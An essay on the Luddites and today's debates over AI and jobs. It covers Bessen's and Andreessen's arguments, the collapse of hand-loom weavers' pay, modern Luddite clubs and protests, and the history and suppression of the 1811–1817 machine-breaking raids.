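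Andreessen makes a broader version of this argument. He says human wants are infinite, so demand is infinite and "job growth can continue forever". In 2025 he told a podcast that it was an "economic fallacy" to expect AI to destroy all the jobs (Fortune, 2025). The record of the past two centuries broadly supports him. Despite all the automation in that time, most adults in rich countries still work, and for far higher wages than a weaver earned in 1810. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, the lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

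However, the argument works only if firms pass their savings on to customers, the former weavers can do the new jobs and live near them, and the goods that people buy with the £293 need human labour. Even if people's wants are infinite, the goods they want may not need human labour.

Andreessen also says that technology must raise wages, because the market pays workers according to their marginal productivity and technology makes them more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the flaw in this argument in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add to output. A technology can lower it while raising average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers. A nearly automatic mill with five employees produces a lot per worker, but its owner might gain almost nothing by hiring a sixth. The two measures often rise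 together, but they don't have to. Andreessen offers "300 years of history" as proof, but the main counterexample comes from the early part of that period.

### What happened to the hand-loom weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Spinners rioted against the machines in 1779 but soon stopped, because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people could easily learn and do at home. Acemoglu and Johnson quote historians who say that many economists of the day generalised from this and expected machinery to be as painless in every trade.

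As late as 1819, David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. But power looms were by then spreading through the cotton industry. Displaced spinners had found work in weaving when it was booming, but the weavers had no similar trade to move into. Hand-loom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less by 1820, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the weavers' wages, adjusted for changes in prices, more than halved over those fourteen years.

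In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his main book and publicly changed his mind. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Robert Skidelsky quotes the passage in *Death to Machines?* (Project Syndicate, 2014) and adds that Ricardo's followers treated it as a lapse. Some economic historians read the chapter more mildly. They think Ricardo was conceding harm in the short run and still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour eventually.

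Bessen's account of weavers is compatible with Ricardo's because they describe different workers. Bessen counts factory workers, mostly over a later period, in an American industry that was growing fast. Ricardo's weavers were the hand-loom weavers of Lancashire, whom factories made obsolete. Bessen himself says that factory wages stagnated for decades and rose sharply only after employers standardised the skills and training that the machines required.

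The usual refutation also leaves out that the collapse was at first in hand-loom weavers' pay rather than their employment. Britain still had twice as many of them as cotton factory workers in 1820, and their number did not start to fall until the 1830s, but they worked for less and less. Counting jobs in 1820 would not have confirmed the Luddites' fears, and Bessen's formula would not have helped, since it holds wages fixed. Power looms were probably not the only cause, because so many people had crowded into this easily learned trade that pay might have fallen anyway.

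Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity was more widely shared only after about 1850, when industry was creating new kinds of work on a large scale. In the bad decades before that, workers could not legally bargain together, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, so they had little power to claim a share of the profits. Machines did make people richer in the long run, but a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 in 1850, too old to benefit much.

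This is a serious reply to the charge of fallacy, though narrower than some critics of AI would like. It supports the claim that a new technology can ruin a large group of workers for the rest of their lives, but not the claim that unemployment will be permanent, since it wasn't permanent in the nineteenth century.

### Whether AI leaves anywhere to go

Other critics of the comparison accept this history but deny that it applies to AI. Displaced spinners moved to weaving, and later generations moved from farms to factories and from factories to offices. But if AI learns to do most kinds of work at about the same time, people who leave one occupation may find that AI is already doing the work in the next.

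Bessen accepts this limit. His formula covers machines that do part of a job, and he wrote in 2018 that demand would no longer matter if AI replaced people completely. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work in some job at almost no cost, so that each person produces ten times as much. With e at 2, employment rises tenfold. If AI does 99 per cent, employment rises a hundredfold, but if AI does 100 per cent, it drops to zero. In practice the market would be saturated long before the hundredfold stage, as the market for cotton was. Even so, rising employment in a partly automated job is weak evidence that people will be needed once the last part is automated. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor".

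People who talk about a singularity undermine their own argument when they call their critics Luddites, because the more AI resembles a takeoff, the less earlier technologies can show about its effect on jobs. In 2015 Bessen named Vinge's singularity as the one scenario in which technology might replace workers on a massive scale, but he set it aside because many computer scientists doubted it. In his manifesto, Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and says that humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff", yet he relies on three centuries of precedent to argue that jobs are safe. He tries to avoid the difficulty by predicting that intelligent machines will augment people rather than replace them, which is the claim in dispute.

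Some of the people most invested in AI do not share his confidence. Vinod Khosla, who invested in OpenAI, expects AI to be able to do 80 per cent of all jobs by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). Fortune summarised a warning from Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as the loss of half of white-collar roles. Either man could be wrong, and employers may not use AI for every job it can do, but such forecasts are hard to put down to ignorance of the technology.

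For now, AI fits Bessen's assumption of partial automation better than theirs, since even OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks. While automation stays partial, whether the number of jobs grows will depend on demand. But the agents are improving fast, and Bessen limited his analysis to the 10 or 20 years after 2018, partly because he thought AI might completely replace many more occupations after that.

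### Panics that come and go

People who use "Luddite" as an insult often have a broader pattern in mind, in which every new technology frightens people and the fear later looks silly. Friedberg gave his own version in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said people are "programmed" to worry because their ancestors had to watch for predators, so they have always expected some catastrophe, such as a great flood, plague or starvation. His examples are badly chosen, since plague killed about a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Old fears also tend to look exaggerated because the people looking back on them belong to societies that survived the dangers.

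Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives much better examples of alarm about new technology. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many consumed them, she wrote, "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The number of radios in American households had risen from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. Many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays. Eighteenth-century critics had similarly worried about novels and "reading mania", and later critics worried about television.

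Amy Orben, a psychologist, thinks these episodes go through four stages. First, a technology spreads and alarms the public, who often link it to a social problem they already worry about. Politicians then take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they treat each technology as unlike the last. By the time they have good evidence, the public is alarmed about a newer technology, and the cycle restarts. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth was condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

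If people were as frightened of radio, novels and television as they are of AI, then fear of a new technology is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Sociologists would call many of these earlier episodes moral panics, in which public alarm is out of proportion to the harm the supposed threat does.

The fading of past panics about technology does not show that the fears were groundless, and Orben does not say it does. She complains that slow research delays the policies that would make technologies benefit society. In her account, a panic usually ends because something newer comes along, which can happen whether or not the old technology was harmful. She quotes a writer who in 1935 listed recent inventions that had alarmed parents, including films, comics, the telephone and the car. Cars went on to become a leading cause of death among the young, and fear of them faded partly because governments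 responded with driving tests, speed limits and seat-belt laws.

Her theory also fits some worries about AI better than others. It concerns children's leisure, so it applies most directly to alarm about teenagers and chatbots. In a moral panic, critics usually worry about other groups and assume that they themselves are immune. But many people who fear AI expect to lose their own jobs, and Hinton and Bengio, who fear something worse, helped invent the technology.

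Orben traces both panic and euphoria to technological determinism, the belief that technology changes society while people can do little to steer it. In a study she cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. People who hold this belief have little reason to ask what rules would help, whether they think AI will ruin everything or fix everything.

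### Loud objectors and quiet users

In his attack on intellectuals, Snow also accepted that somebody might choose to live like Thoreau, with little food and a shorter life, but he had no respect for anyone who tried to impose that choice on the poor. "Industrialisation is the only hope of the poor", he said, and wherever they had the chance, they had left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. On this argument, their decision to leave was better evidence of what they wanted than anything writers said on their behalf.

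Defenders of AI can make the same case with usage figures. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, cites a survey by the software company Adobe in which 86 per cent of 16,000 creators in eight countries used generative AI. On this reading, although artists are reputed to be among AI's fiercest opponents, only a small number of them write the open letters, and the rest use the tools.

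The book compares this figure with responses to the British government's public consultation on copyright and AI. About 10,000 people and organisations replied through its website, and 88 per cent of them wanted AI companies to license creative work in every case. Only 3 per cent backed the government's preferred plan, which would have required creators to opt out. Neither sample represents all creators, because Adobe sells AI tools and people who reply to a consultation usually feel strongly about it. But the book's conclusion that both numbers are true is sensible, since an illustrator can use an image generator every day and still think its maker should have paid for the pictures it was trained on.

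The claim that worriers are a minority is also doubtful on jobs. A Pew survey cited by Northeastern found that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce employment. People may also use AI reluctantly. A freelance illustrator whose competitors work twice as fast with AI may adopt it to keep her clients, but would vote for a rule that restricted its use by everyone. Her use of AI is then evidence of competition, and little evidence of whether she is glad that it exists.

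Farm labourers may have walked willingly into the mills, as Snow says, but hand-loom weavers often did not, even after factory pay had overtaken theirs. For the first two decades of the century the mills had few places for them. But the MIT Stone Center also reports evidence that weavers turned down better-paid factory work because conditions were terrible and they would have lost control over their own time. Hundreds of thousands stayed at their looms and struggled to survive.

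## The case for the Luddites, and the people who now take the name

People who defend the Luddites today usually start with the independence that hand-loom weavers were reluctant to give up. Brian Merchant, who retells the rebellion in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), told NPR that before the factories, textile workers could organise their own day, work beside their families and, in the best circumstances, take a break in the garden. In his account, they blamed the bosses more than the machines for taking that away. A Luddite, he said, asks how a technology will affect the way people live and work, and whether making somebody a lot of money is reason enough to adopt it.

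*We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, applies these questions to AI. It argues that what matters is who decides how people use AI, who benefits and who loses, and that being a Luddite today means refusing "the fatalism of techno-inevitability".

The case for the Luddites rests on two separate claims. The first is that owners choose machines that suit owners, so the people who have to live with a machine should have a say in choosing it. The second is that they may use that say to refuse the machine, and that refusing can be a reasoned decision. Someone who wants workers to share the profits from AI may accept the first claim and still think that a veto would make everybody poorer.

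### Workers and owners

The novelist Thomas Pynchon defended the Luddites in 1984, twenty-five years after C. P. Snow had called literary intellectuals natural Luddites. In *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* he pointed out that the stocking-frame, the knitting machine that Ned Ludd supposedly smashed in 1779, dated from 1589, so nobody in the hosiery districts could have feared it as a novelty. But more and more of the frames belonged to men who "did not work, only owned and hired", and everyone could see that each machine concentrated capital and put a certain number of people out of work. Pynchon called the raids "open-eyed class war". His argument suits Nottinghamshire better than Lancashire, where the steam-powered looms that Luddites attacked were new.

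Pynchon doubted that computers would provoke the same anger, because writers were "stampeding to buy word processors". He also predicted that the next great challenge would come when research in AI, molecular biology and robotics converged. He expected the result to be "amazing and unpredictable", hoped it would catch even the most powerful people off guard, and recommended it to "all good Luddites" as something to look forward to. Vinge had published his article on the singularity the year before.

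Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, drew a political programme from the same history. In *Decelerate Now* (2020), an essay adapted from his book *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), he wrote that the Luddites fought only what they called "Machinery hurtful to Commonality". He is arguing largely with other Marxists. According to Pirani's (2021) review of the book, Mueller rejects their hope that workers could take over the systems giant companies have built, such as Walmart's logistics, and use them to create abundance and leisure.

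According to *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism* (Muldoon, 2021), Mueller argues that employers often introduce technology to control workers, whatever they say about making jobs easier. If a company has designed a warehouse around timing its packers' every movement, the packers will not become free just by owning the company, because they would still have to rebuild the warehouse. Mueller therefore proposes "a decelerationist politics" of slowing change and "undermining technological progress". He used "decelerationist" approvingly before "decel" became a common insult on AI forums. His opponents on the left can reply that machines have also helped to shorten the working week, so a movement that slows technology in general may delay the next reduction.

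The Brookings essay is much milder than Mueller. It calls for rules about where and how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and it cites zoning laws and environmental impact assessments as precedents. It also urges journalists to call a chatbot's false statement an "error" instead of a "hallucination", because people can measure and regulate errors. Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, as the essay discloses. The donations don't discredit the argument, but they do suggest how far the meaning of "Luddite" can move from breaking machines.

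Workers have won some power over AI through ordinary bargaining. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. In a column cited by *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a paper on challenges to claims that AI is inevitable, Merchant called the strike the first workplace battle between humans and AI and wrote that the humans had won. The contract is a good example of what labour critics want, because writers kept the choice for themselves without banning the technology. But screenwriters have a strong union and a small number of large employers, which freelance illustrators lack.

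An older case shows that workers can gain from a machine without having much say over it. When shipping containers arrived, the American longshoremen's union accepted them in return for guaranteed annual pay for life, whether or not its members worked. Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the Luddites, describes the deal in *The Neo-Luddites*, an essay reprinted by the Anarchist Library. Employers cut the workforce by 90 per cent, the union soon lost its power, and the communities around the docks withered. Sale considers the deal a surrender and reports that union leaders later called it a mistake. The hand-loom weavers would probably have accepted it gladly. The dockers of that generation did well financially, so Sale's objection has to be that nobody was left to bargain for the next one.

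### Young people leaving their phones

Most people now in the news as Luddites are not trying to save a trade. The Luddite Club began among high-school students in New York who wanted to spend less time on smartphones and social media. It has since become a non-profit organisation and an international movement, according to *The Luddite Club is For Everyone* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. *Luddite protest in New York* (2025), a blog post, reports that Logan Lane, one of the club's best-known members, said in autumn 2025 that it had chapters in some 25 communities and campuses. The post also describes a march on 27 September 2025, when a mostly young crowd demonstrated outside the Tesla and Apple stores in Manhattan.

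The clubs' ordinary activity is quieter. Pomona College's *The Luddite Club Promotes Healthy Alternatives to Social Media* describes a weekly meeting in California where about two dozen students talk, play games and do the crossword without smartphones. Kaitlyn Ulalisa, who helped found the club, got the idea from a New York Times article and says she had been "very, very, very heavily addicted" to her phone and social media. A student group at the University of Minnesota meets to discuss how to build a community offline, and its founder told the Minnesota Daily that the group is not anti-technology. The Forum on Human Flourishing in Digital Age's web page *Illinois Luddite Society* says the society has no website and lists the times of two weekly meetings and a telephone number with a regularly updated voicemail.

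If every chapter drew as many people as Pomona's, 25 chapters would draw about 600 people a week. That is a rough guess based on one college.

The largest gathering so far under the Luddite name was the Summer of Ludd, a festival of free events in New York. NYC Off Tech's *JUNE* calendar lists it as running from 28 June to 5 July 2026. The anonymous organisers spoke to the press through a puppet made of rubbish from a polluted canal. They advertised with posters, paper guides and a telephone line, and reporters had to sign a scroll promising not to make short videos. Janus Rose, who took part, wrote in 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* that the festival included a phone-free rave, lessons in flirting without dating apps and a play about the original Luddites.

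On the Fourth of July weekend, about a hundred people in pointed gnome hats marched across Lower Manhattan to hold a mock trial of Sam Altman. Witnesses accused him of training models on artists' work and of worsening the climate crisis. The crowd shouted "guilty", and everyone stamped on a giant cardboard phone labelled "ChatGPT". One marcher carried a hammer bearing the Luddites' slogan about Enoch, the smith who made both their hammers and the machines they broke.

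A more conventional event was the Luddite Conference at the New School, a university in Manhattan. It covered the links between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon and the social consequences of AI, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Luddite Conference on Participatory Futures*. Thought Gallery's *The Luddite Conference* lists William Hartung, who writes about military spending, among the speakers. A reporter for The Free Press had to register online and found people in the lobby looking at their phones. She thought the Luddites she met were unusual mainly because they were optimistic that something could be done, although nobody seemed sure what to do.

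The organisers argued that gatherings in public space can do what people now rely on social media for, and they meant the festival to prove it. It showed that a group can fill a park without Instagram, at least in a city where millions of people live close together. But coverage on websites also helped the festival a good deal.

### Against industrial technology itself

An earlier group of New Luddites wanted to give up far more than phones. In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. She had just written a book about people who fell ill after exposure to products such as pesticides, asbestos and contraceptive devices. Her first principle was that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology". Her second was that all technologies are political, because they reflect the interests their makers serve. She wanted society to dismantle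 six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. In their place she favoured community energy from sun, wind and water, and tools that users could understand and design themselves.

Jerry Mander, a critic of television who became the movement's best-known figure, gave the philosophical reason for going so far. In the Los Angeles Times article *Stop the World* (1992), he called for a hard look at a century of promises that technology would bring peace, health, equality and leisure. In Sale's account, Mander holds that a machine has properties that no owner can change, so a nuclear power plant will be dangerous, expensive and centralising "even if saints are in charge of it".

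In April 1996 about 250 people attended the Second Luddite Congress in a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, although there had been no first congress. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* reports that lawyers, engineers, teachers and farmers came and called for a "Revolution of Hearts" through local communities. Many of them admired the Kentucky farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who worked his land with horses and wrote with a pencil. Berry said he was not so much against technology as "for community".

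Some people on this side did turn to sabotage or violence. From the 1980s Earth First!, an American environmental group, disabled logging machinery, and a firm called Ned Ludd Books printed its publications. Sale cites a 1990 estimate that such sabotage cost industry $20 million to $30 million a year. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. Sale thought Kaczynski's manifesto was repetitive and badly argued, but he also wrote that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", according to Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*. Police arrested Kaczynski a few days before the Barnesville congress opened.

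Nobody knows how many people belonged to this movement. The only estimate Sale could find came from a Russian scholar, Felix Rizvanov, who thought that 50 to 100 million people worldwide had rejected the "scientific, technocratic" outlook. Sale could not say whether the figure was valid, or how many of those people would have called themselves Luddites. Even the low end is so far above the 250 people in Barnesville that the estimate is useless as a measure of support.

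The movement collected evidence that people can refuse a technology. Sale's examples include the American supersonic airliner, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and nuclear power. By his account, American companies had started no new nuclear plants since 1978. He thought opponents of nuclear power did well partly because everyone knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas people welcome most technologies before anyone has seen them fail.

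These cases disprove the simplest kind of inevitability claim, but they are weaker evidence that one country's refusal can stop a technology everywhere. Britain and France flew their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, until 2003, and physicists in Europe built a large accelerator instead. High costs did as much as protest to end several of these projects. Refusing nuclear power also did harm, because American utilities burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity.

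### Opposing AI outright

Some academics now take a position on AI close to Mander's on nuclear power. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in the journal Global Political Economy, describes AI as "irredeemably harmful" and argues that it only seems inevitable. It rejects the usual view that AI can solve many of society's problems if people manage its side effects, and sets out ways to oppose AI, some more fundamental than others.

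"Irredeemably" means that better laws and better owners would not help, so anyone making this argument has to explain why the harm can't be separated from the technology. One possible reason is that a leading model requires enormous computing power and a large share of everything people have written, and only a few very rich companies can assemble both. That is a serious argument against the companies at the frontier, but a poor one against AI in general, which includes small programs that a hospital or a university department can train on its own data.

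*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* is easier to defend because it leaves room for people who want a different kind of AI. Its references include both software that traps the programs companies use to copy websites and Masakhane, a grassroots group of Africans who work on language technology for Africa themselves rather than leave AI to others.

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, the astronomer P. K. G. Williams (2026) explains to fellow scientists why they may be "feeling a bit Luddite". Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners turned common land, where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood, into private property. Williams thinks AI companies are doing something similar to the scientific literature, which researchers build together and nobody owns as a whole. The companies hope to earn trillions of dollars, but they pay almost nothing for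 the literature they train models on. One study found that paying for the training material would cost more than the rest of the work. The largest payment to writers that Williams knows of is a settlement of about $1.5 billion over books. AI also makes it easy to produce bad papers, which threatens the review system that keeps the literature worth reading.

The comparison is flawed because villagers lost the use of a field when somebody fenced it, but scientists can still read a paper after a company has trained a model on it. Williams accepts that the two processes work differently. The point about reviewers' time is therefore stronger, since that time does run out. Williams also admits that AI is useful and that, under real economic pressure, only someone with an "extreme ideological commitment" would abstain from it.

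### The trouble with the name

People who call themselves Luddites have to keep explaining that the name does not mean what most people think. When Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine interviewed Sale in the 1990s, his first question was what the Luddites had achieved "Other than arson and a lot of vandalism". The founder of the Minnesota club had to explain that neither her group nor the original movement was against technology. *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word* (Thomas, 2026), published in November, has Ludd's ghost complain that people use his name for grandfathers who cannot make a video call. The historical correction may be right, and it can be checked against the record of the raids, but making it takes time away from talking about AI. Another difficulty with the name is that the men who shot William Horsfall were also Luddites.

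The name "Luddite" has the advantage of getting attention that a milder one would not. The Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", as Stening (2026) noted in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* Adopting the word can also make it less embarrassing when opponents use it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for a moratorium on progress and added, "If such thoughts are Luddite, then I am a Luddite too." Researchers on language have tried to find out whether adopting the word changes anyone else's mind.

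### What "not anti-technology" leaves out

Almost every New Luddite says they oppose the misuse of technology, not technology itself. *Questioning Progress* defends this position by observing that nobody can be against all technology, since that would include pencils and coffee cups. This is true, but it applies to everybody, so it doesn't show which technologies a Luddite would refuse.

The hard cases are machines that harm workers even though no one is exploiting them. Suppose ten translators own their agency together, and a language model lets five of them do all the work. They could each work half the week and share the income, which is about the best outcome a labour critic could ask for, but it would last only until a rival agency halved its prices. If they refuse to use the model, they may lose their customers sooner. Common ownership determines who gets the savings, but it cannot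 make customers need ten translators. Some of those customers are also poor people who could never afford a translator before.

A Luddite can answer that the translators should bargain with the whole industry, as the screenwriters did, or that the state should limit how fast firms adopt the model. Both are real policies, but both make translation more expensive than it could be. "Who decides?" is a good question, but the answer has to include consumers. The Brookings piece discusses workers, students and citizens at length but hardly mentions consumers.

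Glendinning at least named the machines she wanted to get rid of, including computers and television, which most people would refuse to give up. Sale's friends could not give up computers either. John Davis, who edited an environmental magazine, leaned toward the view that technology is inherently evil and spread that view by email. Sale called this a contradiction that nobody was comfortable with. New York's Luddites today demand less of themselves. NYC Off Tech's *APRIL* (2026) newsletter promises "no single prescription" on how far offline to be and does not require anyone to own a flip phone.

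### Different aims under one name

That tolerance makes the movement easy to join but its aims hard to define. In the newsletter's September issue, Nick (2026), its editor, listed a mock trial of Jeff Bezos with labour leaders on the jury, a monthly meeting for New Yorkers who want to resist "automated disempowerment", and a phone-free evening for at most 15 people. He also listed a computer programming class for beginners, who were told to bring a laptop. The group that meets to resist automated disempowerment overlaps with the people who fear superintelligence, most of whom do not call themselves Luddites.

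Such differences matter less when people only want to stop something. Sale describes an unusual alliance of conservatives and liberal populists against the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. The alliance lost but had wide public support. People who fear for their jobs, their children's attention or the climate could all vote against the same data centre.

They would have more trouble agreeing on what to build. The student who gives up Instagram doesn't object to a factory that treats its workers well. Mueller wants people to have power at work, and the Brookings writers want better rules for AI in offices and schools. Glendinning and Sale think industrial society itself is the mistake. A union that bargains over who controls the cranes needs the port to stay busy, while Sale would prefer that much of its trade stopped.

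## What machine-breaking was and what it achieved

Trial records, threatening letters and magistrates' reports to London mostly support the claim by admirers such as Mueller that the Luddite raiders of 1811 to 1817 chose their targets with care. People who use "Luddite" as an insult assume that the raiders hated new machines and achieved nothing by breaking them, and the same evidence mostly supports only the second assumption. Many other groups also broke machines, and some of them succeeded.

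### Three regions, three machines

Power looms were the Luddites' main target only in Lancashire and Cheshire, though popular accounts often describe the Luddites as smashing automatic looms. The University of Cambridge (2012) did so when it announced research by Richard Jones, then a student there, although Jones concentrated on Yorkshire, where the leading raiders were not weavers.

In Nottinghamshire and the surrounding counties, Luddites broke stocking frames, which people had been knitting on for two centuries. They objected to how hosiers, the merchants who rented out the frames and sold the stockings, had begun to use them. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the historian Carl Griffin lists the complaints: low pay, payment in goods instead of cash, workers who had never served an apprenticeship, and wide frames for making "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a broad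 piece of fabric and sewn together instead of knitted to the shape of the leg. In a song included in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the Luddites call for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

The campaign began in February 1811, when knitters in Arnold, a village near Nottingham, disabled frames without breaking them. They entered workshops, took out the jack-wires and left them in local churches as "hostages" until the hosiers agreed to terms. The hosiers did not agree, and on 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain. After magistrates dispersed them, some went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. Higher pay calmed things for a while, but trade worsened, and on 10 November raiders attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One raider died of a gunshot. The rest got inside and destroyed the furniture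 and every wide frame, but left the ordinary frames alone.

Later raiders also broke ordinary frames if the owner paid reduced rates or put women to work on them. Wide frames had let hosiers replace men with women, whom they paid less, so the knitters were campaigning partly to keep women out of men's jobs.

In Yorkshire the raiders were mainly croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising the loose surface fibres, called the nap, and shearing them level. Learning the trade took a seven-year apprenticeship. A gig mill raised the nap mechanically and a shearing frame cut it. Shearmen in Wiltshire had fought both machines in 1802. The Yorkshire raiders mostly attacked shearing frames, starting near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812. By early April, raiders or frightened owners had put most of the frames outside the largest mills out of use.

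The large mills were harder to attack. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. Two nights later some 150 attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, which soldiers were guarding, and the defenders killed two of them. Croppers then tried to murder the owners instead. They failed to kill Cartwright but killed William Horsfall, and the campaign turned into raids for weapons.

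Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms, but their raids overlapped with food riots and radical politics. Wheat reached 126 shillings a quarter in May 1812, double its average price in the 1790s. On 13 April spinners from Stockport joined carters and colliers in a food riot at Macclesfield, and the same crowd then attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms. Jeff Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005) describes an attack that month on a factory at Middleton, where five people died and eighteen were hurt before a crowd of colliers returned to finish the attack.

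### Bargaining by riot

Some workers smashed machines that they used themselves and had nothing against. The standard explanation comes from *The machine breakers* by the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), who was tired of colleagues treating Luddism as a blind reflex. He called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and thought it served the purpose that strikes and unions served later.

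His best evidence is a letter that the town clerk of Nottingham wrote in 1814, when knitters were striking against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the firm's workers owned their frames, so it got no stockings if they stopped work, and an ordinary strike was enough. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on those firms. Otherwise, a hosier whose knitter refused to work could take back the frame and rent it to somebody else. Knitters were also scattered over many villages and had no strike fund, so each had reason to fear that his neighbours would keep working, which they could not do if their frames were broken.

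On this account, workers attacked whatever would hurt their employer most, including machines that were not new and had replaced no one. When miners at Long Benton, near Newcastle, went on strike in March 1789, they wrecked the pithead gear. At other collieries people smashed the engines that pumped water out of the mines, though these engines made deep mining possible and put no miners out of work. In 1802, Wiltshire's shearmen burned their employers' hayricks and cut down their trees.

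Hobsbawm accepted that some workers opposed labour-saving machines as such, but he found that this was less common than the legend suggests and that workers were more selective about which machines they opposed. Rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the bigger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble. Miners accepted blasting because it left the man who cut the coal in the same position as before.

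He thought timing explained much of the lack of resistance. Employers tended to install machines in good years, when people could find other work and few wanted a fight. By the time trade slumped, other workers were running the machines, and the displaced workers no longer had any labour to withhold.

Hobsbawm went too far when he wrote that the East Midlands raids were not directed against new machinery. The stocking frame was old, but the wide version was a recent threat, and the men at Bulwell singled it out. The croppers and the Lancashire weavers also objected to machines that did their jobs. His account fits Nottinghamshire best, and even there it needs to include the cut-ups.

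### Soldiers, spies and hangings

Officials and hosiers in Nottingham first set up a secret committee with £2,000 to pay informers, but this mainly made relations worse. Hobsbawm says that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

Ministers then brought in a bill to make breaking a stocking frame a hanging offence. The maximum sentence had been fourteen years in a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, but it became law on 20 March 1812. Nobody seems to have been hanged under it. Judges preferred to sentence Luddites to death under older laws. In 1814 Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation for life, but it restored hanging in 1817.

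Horn, who relies on counts by the historian George Rudé, says that more than thirty Luddites were hanged in 1812 and 1813. Other estimates run to 60 or 70. According to Horn, the Luddites and the farm rioters of 1830 together killed only two people. Rudé found that in more than twenty major English riots and demonstrations between 1736 and 1848, crowds killed at most a dozen people, while courts hanged 118 and soldiers killed 630.

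Both Horn and Hobsbawm compare the 12,000 troops the government sent against the Luddites with the smaller army the Duke of Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. The comparison exaggerates a little, because Wellington's army later grew much larger. But the government sent the 12,000 troops while it was also fighting Napoleon.

Parliament had also been removing legal protections that workers relied on. Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions. In 1809 Parliament repealed the rules that kept people who had not served an apprenticeship out of the woollen trades, and in 1814 it repealed the general apprenticeship law, which dated from the reign of Elizabeth I. Officials also lost their power to fix wages in 1814.

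### Thompson's Luddites and later ones

The best-known account is the chapter "An Army of Redressers" in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Thompson thought the Luddites were reacting above all to the change in the law. He called their movement a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", by which he meant that the state had once protected custom and was now imposing a free market on people who did not want one. He also argued that they might have started a revolution, and that they had a part in forming a working class conscious of itself.

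The legal part of this account has held up better than the revolutionary part, and Griffin's chronology supports it. Weavers petitioned, and one petition supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. A parliamentary committee looked into their grievances in 1808 and did almost nothing. The repeal for the woollen trades followed in 1809, and the raids in 1811. Horn reports a consensus that Britain was too well governed and too heavily policed for a revolution to break out.

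Later historians doubt that Luddism was one movement with one meaning. According to Griffin's summary, Kevin Binfield studied the Luddites' letters and found that they read much like threatening letters from the previous fifty years, full of religious language and appeals to custom. Katrina Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, objects to histories that treat machine-breaking as a primitive stage on the way to trade unions and the vote. She also shows that much of it happened in fields and on moors.

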